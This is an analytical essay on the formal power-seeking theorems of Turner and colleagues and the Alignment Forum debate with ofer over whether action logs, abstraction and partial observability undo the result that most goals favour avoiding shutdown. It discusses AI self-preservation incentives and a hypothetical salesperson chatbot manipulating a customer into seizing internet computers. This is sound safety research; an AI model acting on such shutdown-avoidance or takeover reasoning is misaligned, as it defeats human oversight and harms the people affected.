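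Proposition 6.9 can also hold when all journeys share an ending, because it compares whole journeys. Suppose the agent in the two-room example can only go left or right, and the accident risk is the same everywhere. The relabelling that matches the left room to part of the right room still works if it leaves the dead state unchanged. Going right therefore tends to be optimal at every discount rate, including in the limit as γ approaches 1, which is how Turner and colleagues define optimality at γ = 1. In a finite MDP, this definition is equivalent to Blackwell optimality.

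### Heat death and Poincaré recurrence

Heat death, a state close to thermal equilibrium in which no usable energy differences remain, would be a shared ending for the whole universe. If every course of action leads there, and a goal assigns the same reward to every version of that equilibrium, then all policies have the same long-run average reward. This assumes that the reward doesn't depend on microscopic differences, because under reversible physical laws two different histories never merge into exactly the same microscopic state.

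Poincaré's recurrence theorem seems to reintroduce cycles. *Miracles and complementarity in de Sitter space* defines the recurrence time as the time an isolated finite system takes to return arbitrarily close to its initial state. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts that Ernst Zermelo pointed out that such returns conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, under which the approach to equilibrium is irreversible.

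*On Thermalization in de Sitter Space* finds that even the slowest relaxation to equilibrium takes far less time than recurrence, and suggests that this holds for finite isolated quantum systems in general. According to *The Trouble with de Sitter Space*, the recurrence time grows roughly as eˢ, where S is the system's entropy. An entropy of 1,000 gives a factor of about 10⁴³⁴, and a gram of water has an entropy above 10²³ in the same units. An agent's discount factor γ would have to be within about e⁻ˢ of 1 for a cycle that long to affect its choices.

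It is uncertain whether the universe as a whole would ever recur. *The Trouble with de Sitter Space* speculates that de Sitter space, a model of an expanding universe dominated by a constant vacuum energy, may always decay before it can recur. *Gravity can significantly modify classical and quantum Poincare recurrence theorems* (2016) calculates that black hole formation can lengthen or shorten the recurrence time. *The Beginning and the End* cites Frank Tipler's proof that a closed universe cannot recur under general relativity, and urges caution about applying recurrence theorems to the universe at all.

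Even if recurrence occurred, it would not restore the shutdown argument. A return close to the initial state counts as a cycle only if we treat nearby states as the same. And if the system eventually returns to a state in which the agent is running, shutdown is not a terminal state.

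## Environments that record every action

A complete record of past actions gives every course of action its own ending, whereas accidents and heat death can lead them all to the same one. In 2021, the commenter ofer argued on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, that such a record makes POWER equal everywhere, so no action gains more of it than any other. Alex Turner accepted the mathematics but disputed what it meant for instrumental convergence.

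### How a record turns an environment into a tree

In one of ofer's examples, a student chooses between starting college and taking a gap year, and describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. Both choices can lead to the same state some years later, with the student in the same job, but only if the state leaves out the blog, because its contents depend on which choice the student made.

The blog is an action log, which is any part of the state from which you can work out all the agent's past actions. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting point, an action log leaves only one route to each state. If the agent also has the same number of actions, k, in every state, the environment is a tree with constant branching. It has one state at the start, k after one step, k² after two, and so on.

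Ofer argued that we can put any MDP into this form by adding a log that influences nothing else. Each action still has the same effect on the rest of the world, so the MDPs with and without the log seem to describe the same situation.

A tree that grows forever has infinitely many states and no cycles, so it falls outside the finite setting that Turner and colleagues define. When Turner raised this, ofer replied that a finite tree is enough. The tree can stop growing after T steps, and the agent then stays in the final state it reaches.

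### Why every branch has the same POWER

POWER averages what an optimal agent could earn from a state, leaving out the reward of that state itself. Let Vₙ be the optimal value of a state that is n steps from the end of the tree. In a final state the agent collects the same reward r forever, so V₀ = r/(1−γ). For earlier states,

Vₙ₊₁ = r + γ · max(k independent copies of Vₙ).

The copies are independent because the k branches share no states and the rewards are IID. The formula doesn't depend on which branch the agent is in, so any two states with the same number of steps left have the same distribution of optimal values and therefore the same POWER. In an infinite tree, the trees below any two states are identical, so all states have equal POWER if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.

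In a finite tree, POWER still falls over time. With two actions at each of ten steps and uniform rewards, the agent can reach 1,024 final states at the start, and its farsighted POWER is 1024/1025. Its POWER is 2/3 one step before the end and 1/2 in a final state. But the agent's choices don't affect how fast its POWER falls.

Turner objected that the argument covers only IID rewards, while his theorems no longer required them. Other distributions can make POWER unequal, for example by rewarding only one final state. But dropping the IID assumption does not restore a tendency for most reward functions to favour one action over another. In a finite tree, we can swap every state below one action with its counterpart below another. The swap turns each reward function that strictly favours the first action into one that strictly favours the second, and vice versa. Every orbit therefore contains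 equal numbers of reward functions strictly favouring each action, at every discount rate.

Ofer also claimed that POWER is equal whenever the full action history can be inferred from every state, but this is too strong if the environment is random. Suppose one state offers two actions that each lead to a known final state, while another offers two actions that each lead to a coin toss between two final states. A log can record the actions in both cases. With uniform rewards, the first state has a farsighted POWER of 2/3. The second has only 37/60, or about 0.62, because each action yields an average of two draws, which varies less than a single draw. POWER is therefore exactly equal only if the environment is deterministic or chance affects every branch in the same way.

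### One shutdown ending or 512

Suppose an agent chooses between shutdown, A and B. After A or B, it makes nine more yes-or-no choices. Each sequence of choices leads to a different final state, so A and B can each lead to 512 final states. The agent's reward depends only on its final state, and the rewards of these states are drawn IID from a continuous distribution.

If shutdown leads to a single final state, there are 1,025 final states in total, each equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best with probability 1/1025, or about 0.1 per cent.

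Now suppose that after shutdown the agent still produces nine yes-or-no outputs. The log records them, but they no longer affect anything else. Shutdown then leads to 512 final states that differ only in the log. There are 1,536 final states in total, and shutdown is best with probability 512/1,536, or 1/3. With uniform rewards, the farsighted POWER of being shut down rises from 1/2 to 512/513, the same as after A or B.

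Recording every action increases the number of options because Turner and colleagues count distinct visit distributions, not sequences of outputs. In a terminal state without a log, every output leads back to the same state, so all policies have the same visit distribution and count as one option. With a log, each output leads to a different state, so every sequence of outputs counts as a separate option.

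A partial record gives intermediate results. If the log keeps only the first m outputs after shutdown, shutdown is best with probability 2ᵐ/(2ᵐ + 1024). This probability is 0.8 per cent for three outputs and 5.9 per cent for six.

Turner used this difference to defend the shutdown argument. He replied that Ofer's log keeps recording the agent's choices even after an explosion destroys the agent, which no ordinary object could do. A destroyed agent can no longer affect the world, so the usual reasons for avoiding destruction apply. This is the case with probability 1/1025. Ofer had already agreed that an environment where the agent can lose all its influence does not have constant branching, and that POWER would generally track keeping that influence.

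But ofer also described a less drastic shutdown, in which someone seals a robot in a box. The robot can still move, and the log still records its movements, but nothing it does affects the world outside. If the box is a small enough part of the environment, ofer argued, the robot is effectively dead. Under IID rewards, however, it has as many options as before, because every arrangement inside the box has its own independent reward. People would call this robot powerless because they care mostly about what happens outside the box. POWER under IID rewards can therefore differ sharply from the everyday idea of power, even if the log is physically realistic.

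### Goals that ignore the log

Turner's main reply was that adding a log does not change the behaviour of an agent whose goal ignores the log. If such an agent tends to avoid shutdown in the original environment, where rewards are IID, it still tends to avoid shutdown after the log is added. In the example, such a goal gives the same reward to all 512 logged versions of shutdown. If that shared reward is a single draw, shutdown is again best with probability 1/1025.

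These rewards are no longer IID over the enlarged set of states, because states that differ only in the log always have equal rewards. Giving each logged state its own independent reward instead would define a different and much larger class of goals. Turner held that most goals in this class favour no particular action, and he saw no problem in that. He argued that the choice of state determines which goals an agent can have, and that the theory should reflect this.

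He also explained why the tendency disappears. A reward function that can depend on the log can reward any chosen sequence of actions by giving 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. Rohin Shah had used a similar construction to show that any behaviour can maximize some goal over histories. Ofer answered that environments without a log also have goals without instrumental incentives, such as a reward function that gives every state the same reward. But Turner's claim was about how easily we can find such goals. He challenged ofer to write a reward function for Pac-Man, using only the state of the game, that makes a patient agent begin by circling the level counterclockwise. Such functions exist, but they are hard to specify.

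Ofer found it implausible that a log making up a tiny part of the world could change what most goals favour. Turner replied that the log's structure mattered, not its size. Both views make sense once we distinguish the size of the log from the number of states it creates. A log of 1,000 yes-or-no choices takes up only 125 bytes, but it can turn one state into about 10³⁰¹. If each of these states has an independent reward, the log can dominate the count.

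The results are very different for goals that give the log only limited weight. Suppose the reward of each final state is the sum of a physical part and a log part. The physical part is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and is the same for all 512 logged versions of shutdown. The log part is drawn uniformly between 0 and w, independently for each logged state.

| Largest log part, w | Chance that shutdown is best |
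|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 3.7% |
| No physical part | 33.3% |

Even if the log can contribute as much to the reward as the physical world, shutdown is best less than 4 per cent of the time. At least one of the 512 versions of shutdown will probably have a high log reward, but all 512 share a single random draw for the physical reward, while each of the 1,024 active endings has its own. Ofer's intuition about tiny logs is therefore right for goals of this kind, and it supports Turner's conclusion that agents with ordinary goals would still avoid shutdown. The 1/3 result requires goals under which the rewards of two physically identical worlds are no more alike than those of any other two.

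The two also disagreed about whether a preference for simple goals would restore the power-seeking tendency. Ofer proposed weighting goals by how likely we are to encounter an AI that pursues them, which should favour goals with short descriptions. Very few of the goals that depend on a long action log have short descriptions, because an arbitrary goal has to specify a reward for every possible log. Turner replied that many simple goals depend on past actions too. Both claims can be true, since Ofer's is about how few log-dependent goals are simple. Whether the tendency returns depends on how many simple goals depend on the log and how strongly, and neither of them estimated that.

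### Cameras and reversible physics

Turner called including the blog a strange modelling choice, and said that conclusions about power-seeking should hold under any plausible choice. Ofer replied that a realistic model may contain a log without anyone adding one. If a robot works in a room with a security camera and the state includes the footage, the footage is an action log. If the state gives the location of every atom, different actions may always leave different traces.

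Turner argued that ofer's original log was special because it separated the state neatly into a history of actions and everything else. But ofer was right on this point, because the proof of equal POWER uses only the shape of the tree and does not need this separation. A record scattered across the positions of billions of atoms therefore works as well as a written list.

Ofer's most general example was deterministic physics that is reversible in time. The present state then determines the past as well as the future, so two different histories never lead to the same state unless, ofer allowed, they differ only in actions that have exactly the same effect. In a later forum post, Turner agreed that reversible dynamics lead to a different world state for each sequence of actions, and that goals over fully observed states then show no general tendency.

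The argument depends on what "reversible" means when an agent acts on the world from outside. Suppose a robot on a circular track can move one place left or right. Each move is reversible, but moving left and then right returns the robot to where it started, and the state doesn't record that it moved. An action log requires the stronger condition that no two combinations of a state and an action lead to the same next state.

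A finite world cannot record every action forever. With N states and k actions, there are kN state-action pairs but only N possible next states, so if k is at least 2, some pairs must lead to the same state. A world with N states can hold a full record of at most log N / log k actions. One megabyte of memory, for example, can record about 8 million yes-or-no choices before new entries have to overwrite old ones. Ofer's finite tree keeps a full record only because it ends before the record fills up. Recording every action forever requires infinitely many states, and the theorems do not apply to infinite state spaces.

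Physics also differs from ofer's tree if the agent is itself part of the physical world. After someone switches the agent off, the positions of the atoms may still preserve a trace of everything it did, but it makes no more choices. Reversible physics keeps different pasts distinct, but it does not give a destroyed agent k new options at every step. The constant branching therefore stops at shutdown, which is where it matters for the shutdown argument.

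### The chatbot salesperson

Ofer and Turner tested their positions on a chatbot that acts as a salesperson. Each episode is one exchange with a customer, and the state is all the text that the chatbot and the customer have written. Ofer asked whether the state includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. If it does, the customer cannot reduce the number of transcripts the chatbot can produce, and POWER is equal across the chatbot's choices.

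Turner agreed, and concluded that most goals over transcripts favour no particular message. Ofer objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that a model containing only text excludes these possibilities, which belong to a model of the wider world. A goal over transcripts gives the agent no reason to acquire money or computers, because neither affects which text it can write next.

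Ofer then proposed a model that does include the wider world. The state now gives the location of every atom in an Earth-like environment. The chatbot's messages appear there at each step, although no computer in that world runs the chatbot. The chatbot's goal is to maximize the customer's payments. One message might persuade the customer to start a program that takes over most of the computers on the internet, so that nobody can interfere with the payments.

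Turner replied that the payment goal may well favour such a message, but one example does not establish instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals. He also argued that if each sequence of messages leads to a different world, the new environment has the same tree structure as a program that writes one string after another. The theorems depend only on this structure, so describing the states as worlds full of people and banks cannot create a tendency that the plain strings lack. This argument is conclusive if arbitrary goals over states are the right ones to count.

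Turner also asked how people could interfere with the chatbot if nothing could stop its next message. Ofer answered that the chatbot might cause a program to hack a bank and send huge payments, and that someone at the bank might notice and shut the program down. The chatbot's messages would keep appearing, but they might no longer affect the payments.

An agent can keep full control over its messages but lose control over what its goal depends on. Suppose a chatbot can send a careful message, after which 512 possible continuations each lead to a different total payment. If it sends a careless message instead, the bank freezes the account, and all 512 continuations lead to the same total. Both messages lead to the same number of world states, so arbitrary goals over world states favour neither. But if we draw an independent reward for each possible total, and the frozen total is not among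 the other 512, the careful message is best with probability 512/513.

Even with that count, we know little about what a chatbot that wants the largest payment would do. Its best message is the one that leads to the most money, which depends on the size of the possible payments rather than their number. Ofer's scenario is a good reason to worry about that goal, but it does not show that most goals have the same effect.

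If the operator can end the chat, the chatbot can write nothing after being cut off, so transcripts that end early have fewer continuations than the rest. Turner pointed out that POWER under IID rewards is then no longer equal, which fits what ofer had said about agents that can lose their influence. Most of their disagreement about the chatbot therefore arose because the example didn't specify whether its outputs still count after people stop responding, or which goals to include.

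### Never repeating and staying in control

The exchange involves two easily confused properties: whether an environment ever repeats a state, and whether an agent's choices keep making a difference. In the two-room example, an agent that moves between R1 and R2 keeps its influence even though its states repeat. If the world has a running clock, no state ever repeats, but a destroyed agent still has no influence.

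Non-repetition alone can strengthen the tendency to avoid shutdown. In the example with A and B, suppose there is no log and the final state depends only on how many times the agent chose "yes". Nine choices give ten possible final states after A and ten after B, so shutdown is best with probability 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. If we add a log that stops at shutdown, the active branches have 1,024 final states and the probability falls to 0.1 per cent. Only a log that continues after shutdown raises it to 1/3.

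If the agent can shut down at any time, a log that stops at shutdown also makes late shutdown more likely to be optimal than early shutdown. Suppose that at each of ten steps the agent can go left, go right or shut down. It can stay active throughout in 1,024 ways. It can shut down at the first step in one way, at the second in two, at the third in four and so on, which makes 1,023 ways in total. If each of these 2,047 recorded endings has an independent reward, shutting down immediately is best with probability 1/2047, or about 0.05 per cent. Shutting down at the last step is best about a quarter of the time, and shutting down at some point is best almost half the time.

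If the goal assigns all these shutdown endings a single shared reward, shutting down at any point is best with a probability of only 1/1025. With the record, avoiding immediate shutdown is still best for most goals, but eventually shutting down is best for about half of them. The record therefore changes the incentive an operator faces only if the operator is willing to wait to switch the agent off.

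## Grouping states so that the world repeats again

A room described atom by atom never returns to an earlier state, because the air moves, dust settles and the robot's motor wears down. But a description that gives only the robot's location has a handful of states, and these recur if the robot returns to its charger every evening. The cycle-counting theorem can therefore apply to a coarse description of a world even if it doesn't apply to the full one, as long as the coarse description groups the detailed states in the right way.

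### When a grouped process is itself an MDP

*An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a mapping from states to abstract states, each of which represents a group of detailed states. The grouped process may not be an MDP. Suppose a robot's battery lasts for two steps away from the charger, and the abstract states are "at the charger", "at the desk" and "stranded". A robot that has just reached the desk can stay for one more step, but if it stays for another after that, it will be stranded. The next abstract state therefore depends on how long the robot has been at the desk, which the current abstract state doesn't include.

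Bisimulation is a condition that rules this out. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a class only if they have the same reward and, for every action a and every class C,

P(C | s₁, a) = P(C | s₂, a),

where P(C | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to some state in C. The two states may lead to different detailed states, as long as they lead to the same classes with the same probabilities. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) takes its definition of bisimulation from Givan and colleagues (2003), and notes that Li and colleagues (2006) described the same condition as "model-irrelevance". In its example, a grouping keeps the location of the dishes in a room and how dirty they are, but ignores the wallpaper.

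The condition on probabilities makes the grouped process an MDP, because the current class and action are enough to predict the next class. Adding the condition on rewards preserves optimal policies. With one step left, s₁ and s₂ have the same value because they have the same reward. If all states in a class have the same value with n steps left, the same is true with n+1 steps left, because each action leads to the same classes with the same probabilities. An agent can therefore look up the best action for its class and ignore the details. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls this property optimal policy equivalence. It also holds for average reward if there are finitely many classes. In the grouped process, a policy that responds to the details is equivalent to one that uses memory or chance, and neither improves the best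 average in a finite MDP.

*Realizable Abstractions* (2025) describes bisimulation as a way to find a smaller MDP. For a given goal, we can start by putting all states with the same reward in one class. We then split a class whenever the same action gives two of its states different probabilities of reaching some class, and repeat until no class needs splitting. The final grouping therefore depends on both the goal and the dynamics.

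*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists five types of state grouping that Li and colleagues distinguished, only one of which preserves the one-step model of the environment. The others preserve only values or best actions, which depend on the reward function. They are of little use here because the environment stays fixed in the power-seeking theorems while the reward function varies.

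### A charging robot with a clock

Suppose a robot at its charger can stay there, go to a desk, go to a window or shut down for good. From the desk or window, it must return to the charger on the next step. The state includes a clock that never stops, even after shutdown, so no state repeats and there are no RSDs to count.

If the robot's goal doesn't depend on the time, we can merge states that differ only in their clock reading. States in the same class then have the same reward, and each action takes them all to the same next class, so the grouping is a bisimulation. The grouping has four classes, and shutdown is a terminal state again. From the charger, the robot can reach four RSDs. The last column gives the chance that each RSD is average-optimal if each class's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

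| Long-run behaviour | RSD | Chance of being average-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | e(∅) | 37.5% |
| Stay at the charger | e(charger) | 25% |
| Alternate between charger and desk | ½(e(charger) + e(desk)) | 18.75% |
| Alternate between charger and window | ½(e(charger) + e(window)) | 18.75% |

Corollary 6.14 applies because the charger is a second 1-cycle. For most reward functions on the four classes, avoiding shutdown is average-optimal; when rewards are drawn uniformly, the probability is 62.5 per cent. If the goal ignores an action log, states that differ only in that log can be merged, as with the clock.

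But the theorem now covers only goals whose reward is constant within each class. This excludes a goal that rewards being at the desk on one particular afternoon, because the grouping merges states that this goal rewards differently. A goal that rewards being at the desk every day at noon can still be covered if the classes keep track of the time of day. No grouping helps in the earlier stopping example, because every stopping point has a different reward.

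The dynamics can also prevent states from being merged. If the robot's battery loses a little capacity with every charge, its range keeps shrinking, and "at the charger" splits into many classes that the robot never revisits.

### The same choice, counted two ways

Suppose an agent can go left, where it can reach any of four final states, or right, where it can reach either of two. If all six have IID continuous rewards, going left is optimal with probability 2/3.

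Now suppose the four states on the left differ only in details irrelevant to the goal, such as the position of some dust. They then form one class with a single reward. If that class and the two states on the right have independent rewards, going left is optimal with probability 1/3 and going right with probability 2/3.

Both results follow from the same theorem. Consider the three simplest goals over the classes, each of which gives 1 to one class and 0 to the others. Two of the three favour going right. If we instead treat all six states as separate, these three goals fall into two different orbits:

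- The two goals that favour the right each give 1 to a single state. Their orbit has six members, four of which favour the left.
- The goal that favours the left gives 1 to four states. Its orbit has 15 members, of which one favours the left and the other 14 are ties.

So in both orbits, more goals favour the left than the right, even though most of the three goals we began with favour the right. The result changes because the detailed orbits contain many goals that distinguish between positions of the dust.

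### Who chooses the states

If the result depends on the grouping, the theorems may seem to depend on an arbitrary modelling choice. Turner once thought so himself, but he argues against it in his post *MDPs are not subjective*. The post begins with an agent that can move down to one final state or right towards three others. With IID continuous rewards, moving down is best in a quarter of cases when the agent is patient enough. A critic could claim that the single final state is really a million states that look alike to us, in which case moving down would almost always be best. Similarly, the "game over" state that Pac-Man enters when the red ghost catches him might really be 5 googolplex states. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.)

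Turner replies that a real agent has a particular interface with its environment. For example, it might observe game screens and act by sending numbers to the computer running the game. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, these encodings and the actual dynamics determine the MDP. Anyone can check how many different screens the encoding allows, so Turner calls the "5 googolplex" claim "both falsifiable and false". He grants that if reward functions could distinguish that many versions of the same death, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

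The researcher Adam Shimi agreed with Turner's conclusion but objected that the subjective choice now lies in the interface. Someone could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, being caught by the red ghost, and surviving. Each direction would then lead to one final state, so survival would no longer offer more options than death. Shimi thought practical needs limit this choice. An agent with only three states would play badly, while recording every action would complicate the model. He expected reasonable models between these extremes to give mostly similar results about power-seeking.

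Turner replied that an agent's encoding is an empirical question. To predict how future agents will behave, he proposed considering the encodings that designers might use, assigning a distribution of goals to each, and applying the theorems to every combination. He thought it plausible that the encoding would make little difference in practice, but did not claim that this was so.

Turner is right that nobody can add states to an agent whose encodings are known. Shimi's objection still applies to agents that nobody has built yet, because we don't know which interface they will have. But even a known interface does not determine how many states to count. In the dust example, the agent may be able to see all six final states in both calculations. The results differ because the goals group those states differently. An encoding sets the finest distinctions that a reward function can make, but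 a cleaning robot whose camera records the wallpaper may still have a goal that doesn't depend on it. To apply the theorems, we therefore need to know both what the agent can observe and which differences its possible goals are likely to reward.

### Cycles that almost match

Even with a suitable grouping, Theorem 6.13 requires exact copies. Turner and colleagues expect similar rooms to provide them, but real rooms match only roughly. Suppose a robot can patrol between two spots in either of two rooms, and a patch of carpet slows it slightly in the second. Its RSD, the share of time it spends at each spot, is (0.50, 0.50) in the first room and (0.51, 0.49) in the second. Relabelling states only reorders these numbers, so neither RSD is a copy of the other and the theorem does not apply.

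For a fixed continuous distribution of rewards, this barely matters. If the two spots in the second room have rewards c and d, the carpet changes that room's average by 0.01 × (c − d). With rewards between 0 and 1, the change is at most 0.01, so it can affect which room is better only if the averages were already within 0.01 of each other. With independent uniform rewards, the better room changes for about 0.5 per cent of reward functions. The changes in the two directions cancel out, so each room is still best with probability 1/2.

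The same argument works for larger sets of RSDs. If a perturbation changes every RSD's average reward by at most δ, it can affect the choice between two sets only when their best averages are within 2δ of each other. If exact ties have probability zero, the probability of such a near-tie shrinks to zero as δ does.

"Most" is a stronger claim, because it has to hold in every orbit, including those with many near-ties. If the four spots have rewards of 100, 50, 50 and 1 in some order, the first room is better in seven of the 12 distinct arrangements. If the two middle rewards are 51 instead of 50, it is better in only five. Without the carpet, the count would be six to six in both cases. So neither room wins or ties in every orbit. Making the carpet's effect smaller doesn't change this, because we can always bring the middle rewards close enough to the average of the highest and lowest to get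 the same result.

A large number of options doesn't restore the claim either. Suppose an agent can shut down or settle in any of 999 places. Wherever it settles, random disturbances push it into two corridors, where it spends 0.5 per cent of its time each. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown is average-optimal with probability 0.6 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent without the disturbances. But now consider the orbit of a reward function that gives −1 to one state and 0 to all the others:

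- If the −1 is on shutdown, staying active is better.
- If it is on either corridor, shutdown is better, because an active agent cannot avoid the corridors.
- If it is anywhere else, the agent can avoid it in the long run, so staying active ties with shutting down.

Shutdown therefore wins for twice as many members of this orbit as staying active does, despite the 999 alternatives. The active agent loses by only 0.005 per step when the −1 is on a corridor, while shutdown loses by 1 per step when the −1 is on shutdown, but the count weights every member equally, whatever the margin. The original result still holds in any orbit where every member's margin between the two sets is too large for the perturbation to reverse.

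Ofer raised a similar problem for Pac-Man. If a ghost moves at random and the final screen shows where it was, an agent that dies immediately is certain to reach one particular screen, but an agent that keeps playing cannot be sure which final screen it will reach. Its RSDs spread their weight over many screens, so none of them is an exact copy of the RSD for immediate death. The paper's claim about Pac-Man therefore depends on the ghosts moving predictably.

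These calculations assume that the RSDs change only slightly, but a small change in transition probabilities can have a much larger effect on them. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* describes approximate bisimulation, which groups states whose rewards and transition probabilities are close but not equal. Both this paper and *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) bound how much value an agent can lose by using the grouped model's optimal policy in the original environment.

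But a grouping that costs an impatient agent little can be disastrous for a patient one. Suppose working at a desk earns 1 per step but carries a 0.001 chance per step of a permanent breakdown, after which the robot earns nothing. A grouping that tolerates errors of 0.001 may merge this desk with a safe one. If the grouped model treats both as safe, the robot will choose the risky desk over a safe window that earns 0.9 per step. Multiplied by 1−γ, the risky desk's true value is

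(1−γ) / (1 − 0.999γ).

At γ = 0.9 this is 0.99, so the robot chose correctly. At γ = 0.9999 it is 0.09, a tenth of what the window would have earned. As γ approaches 1, it approaches zero, because the robot spends almost all its time broken.

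## Partial observability and goals defined over histories

In every example so far, the robot could observe exactly which state it was in. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a later paper that the real world is not fully observable. For example, a robot's camera shows only one room, and a chatbot has access only to the text it receives.

The usual model of partial observability is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) helped bring it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP adds a set of observations to an MDP. The agent does not see the state, but after each action it receives an observation whose probability depends on the action and the new state.

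The agent can summarize everything it has seen in a belief b, a probability distribution over the hidden states. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b).

The sum gives the probability that the action would lead to s′, the factor in front adjusts for how well s′ explains the observation, and the denominator makes the new beliefs add up to 1. The current belief and the action are enough to predict the next belief, so beliefs form their own MDP. *POMDP Tutorial* calls the belief a "sufficient statistic" for this reason. Plans then depend on information states instead of world states, as *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* puts it.

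### Beliefs that never return

In a standard example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and an agent can listen before opening one. In the tutorial's version, listening gives the correct side 85 per cent of the time. If the agent starts with even odds and hears the tiger once on the left and once on the right, it returns to even odds.

This depends on the sensor being equally accurate on both sides. Suppose it is right 85 per cent of the time when the tiger is on the left, but only 75 per cent when it is on the right. Each "left" multiplies the odds of left against right by 0.85/0.25 = 17/5, and each "right" multiplies them by 0.15/0.75 = 1/5. After x lefts and y rights, the odds are

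17ˣ / 5ˣ⁺ʸ.

Because 17 and 5 are different primes, every pair (x, y) gives different odds. An agent that keeps listening therefore never holds the same belief twice, and its belief determines how many times it has listened. The MDP over beliefs has infinitely many states, even though the tiger never moves and the hidden state stays the same.

Some policies still produce cycles. In the usual version of the problem, opening a door causes the tiger to be placed at random again, so an agent that listens twice and then opens a door keeps returning to the belief that the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. But the finite theorem requires a finite set of states, and no finite set contains every belief an agent could reach in this problem.

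Rearranging rewards is also awkward here. If the goal concerns the tiger, the reward of a belief is the average of the rewards of the two hidden states, weighted by the probabilities the belief assigns to them. Swapping the rewards of two beliefs usually produces a function that no pair of state rewards could give. An agent with that reward function cares about what it believes, regardless of the hidden state.

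We can avoid this by keeping rewards on the hidden states and asking what the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent can shut down or go through one of two doors, which lead to different rooms where it must stay. It doesn't know which door leads to which room. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown is best with probability 1/2 if the agent has no information, because either door then gives it the average of two draws. If it gets one signal that is 85 per cent accurate, the probability is

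1 − (0.85 × 2/3 + 0.15 × 1/3) ≈ 38 per cent.

With full information it is 1/3. Poor sensors therefore weaken the tendency to avoid shutdown, because an option counts for less if the agent can't reliably choose it.

An agent that can listen without limit faces the same problem as the earlier agent that should always stop later. A majority vote over three signals is 94 per cent accurate, and more signals can bring the accuracy arbitrarily close to 100 per cent but never to it. If one room is better than every alternative, a patient agent always gains by listening longer, so no average-optimal policy exists.

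### What a goal can depend on

A goal can assign a utility to a whole history instead of summing rewards for states. The history can include only the agent's observations, or both its observations and its actions. This choice affects the count more than the sensor does.

Suppose a robot on a long track starts by pressing "on" or "off". After "on" it makes n moves, each one place left or right, and sees its position after each move. After "off" it sees a blank screen and can still issue n commands, but they have no effect. The table gives the number of endings to which a goal can assign different values, and the chance that "off" is best if the value of each of these endings is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

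| The goal depends on | Endings after "on" | Endings after "off" | "Off" is best, n = 2 | "Off" is best, n = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | n + 1 | 1 | 25% | 9.1% |
| Observation history | 2ⁿ | 1 | 20% | 0.2% |
| History of observations and actions | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 50% | 50% |

Moving left then right leads to the same final position as moving right then left but produces a different observation history, so the second row has more endings than the first. In the last row, the goal also distinguishes between commands given after "off", even though they have no effect. With n = 2 there are eight complete sequences of actions, four starting with each button. Of the eight goals that give 1 to a single sequence and 0 to the rest, four favour "on" and four favour "off". More complicated goals also split evenly, as they did with an action log.

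Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used goals of this last kind to show that calling an agent a utility maximizer means little. Any policy maximizes the utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". According to AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, others had made the basic observation before him. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner gave a shorter version, in which humanity maximizes a function that is 1 if the history of the universe turns out as it did and 0 otherwise.

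Shah assumed that the agent runs forever, so the construction needs a change if episodes can end early. With ten steps, an agent whose policy is to shut down at the first step earns 1 in total by following it, whereas an agent that deviates at the first step and follows the policy afterwards earns 9. A commenter on Shah's post proposed giving zero utility at every step after the first deviation, which fixes the problem.

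### The theorem for observation histories

Turner's follow-up to the original paper, an Alignment Forum post, drops the MDP. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps T. At each step it takes one of finitely many actions and receives one of finitely many observations, whose probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far. A utility function assigns a number to each complete observation history. Nothing has to repeat, and the agent need not see the full state.

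Turner argues that the original proofs never really depended on MDPs. They compare finite sets of vectors. In an MDP, each vector gives the time a policy spends in each state. When goals are defined over histories, it gives the probability that a policy produces each history. In both cases, the agent weights each vector's entries by its goal and picks the vector with the highest total.

Suppose the options after one action contain n separate copies of the options after a second action, each made by a different swap of histories. Then for every utility function, at least n/(n+1) of its rearrangements make the first action at least as good as the second. When n is greater than 1, this is stronger than the original paper's bound of "at least half".

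The proof is short when the second action leads to a single history d and the first leads to n others. If an arrangement gives d higher utility than all n alternatives, swapping the utility of d with that of any alternative makes that alternative the best, so the new arrangement favours the first action. There are n such swaps, and each can be reversed by swapping the utilities of d and the best alternative. Every arrangement that favours d therefore has n partners that favour the first action, and no two arrangements that favour d share a partner.

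In Turner's example, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps and flips one pixel per step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions no longer affect what it observes. If it flips the second pixel, it keeps control. With a 100-by-100 image, it then has 10,000 choices at each of the 49 remaining steps, so it can produce 10¹⁹⁶ different histories, while dying leads to only one. For any goal that assigns a utility to each history, at most one in about 10¹⁹⁶ rearrangements of those utilities among the histories strictly favours dying.

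The argument also works without death. If the first pixel instead left the agent with only two working pixels from then on, the agent could still produce 2⁴⁹ histories. Full control would allow about 10¹⁸¹ times as many, so the guarantee would be almost as strong as in the case of death.

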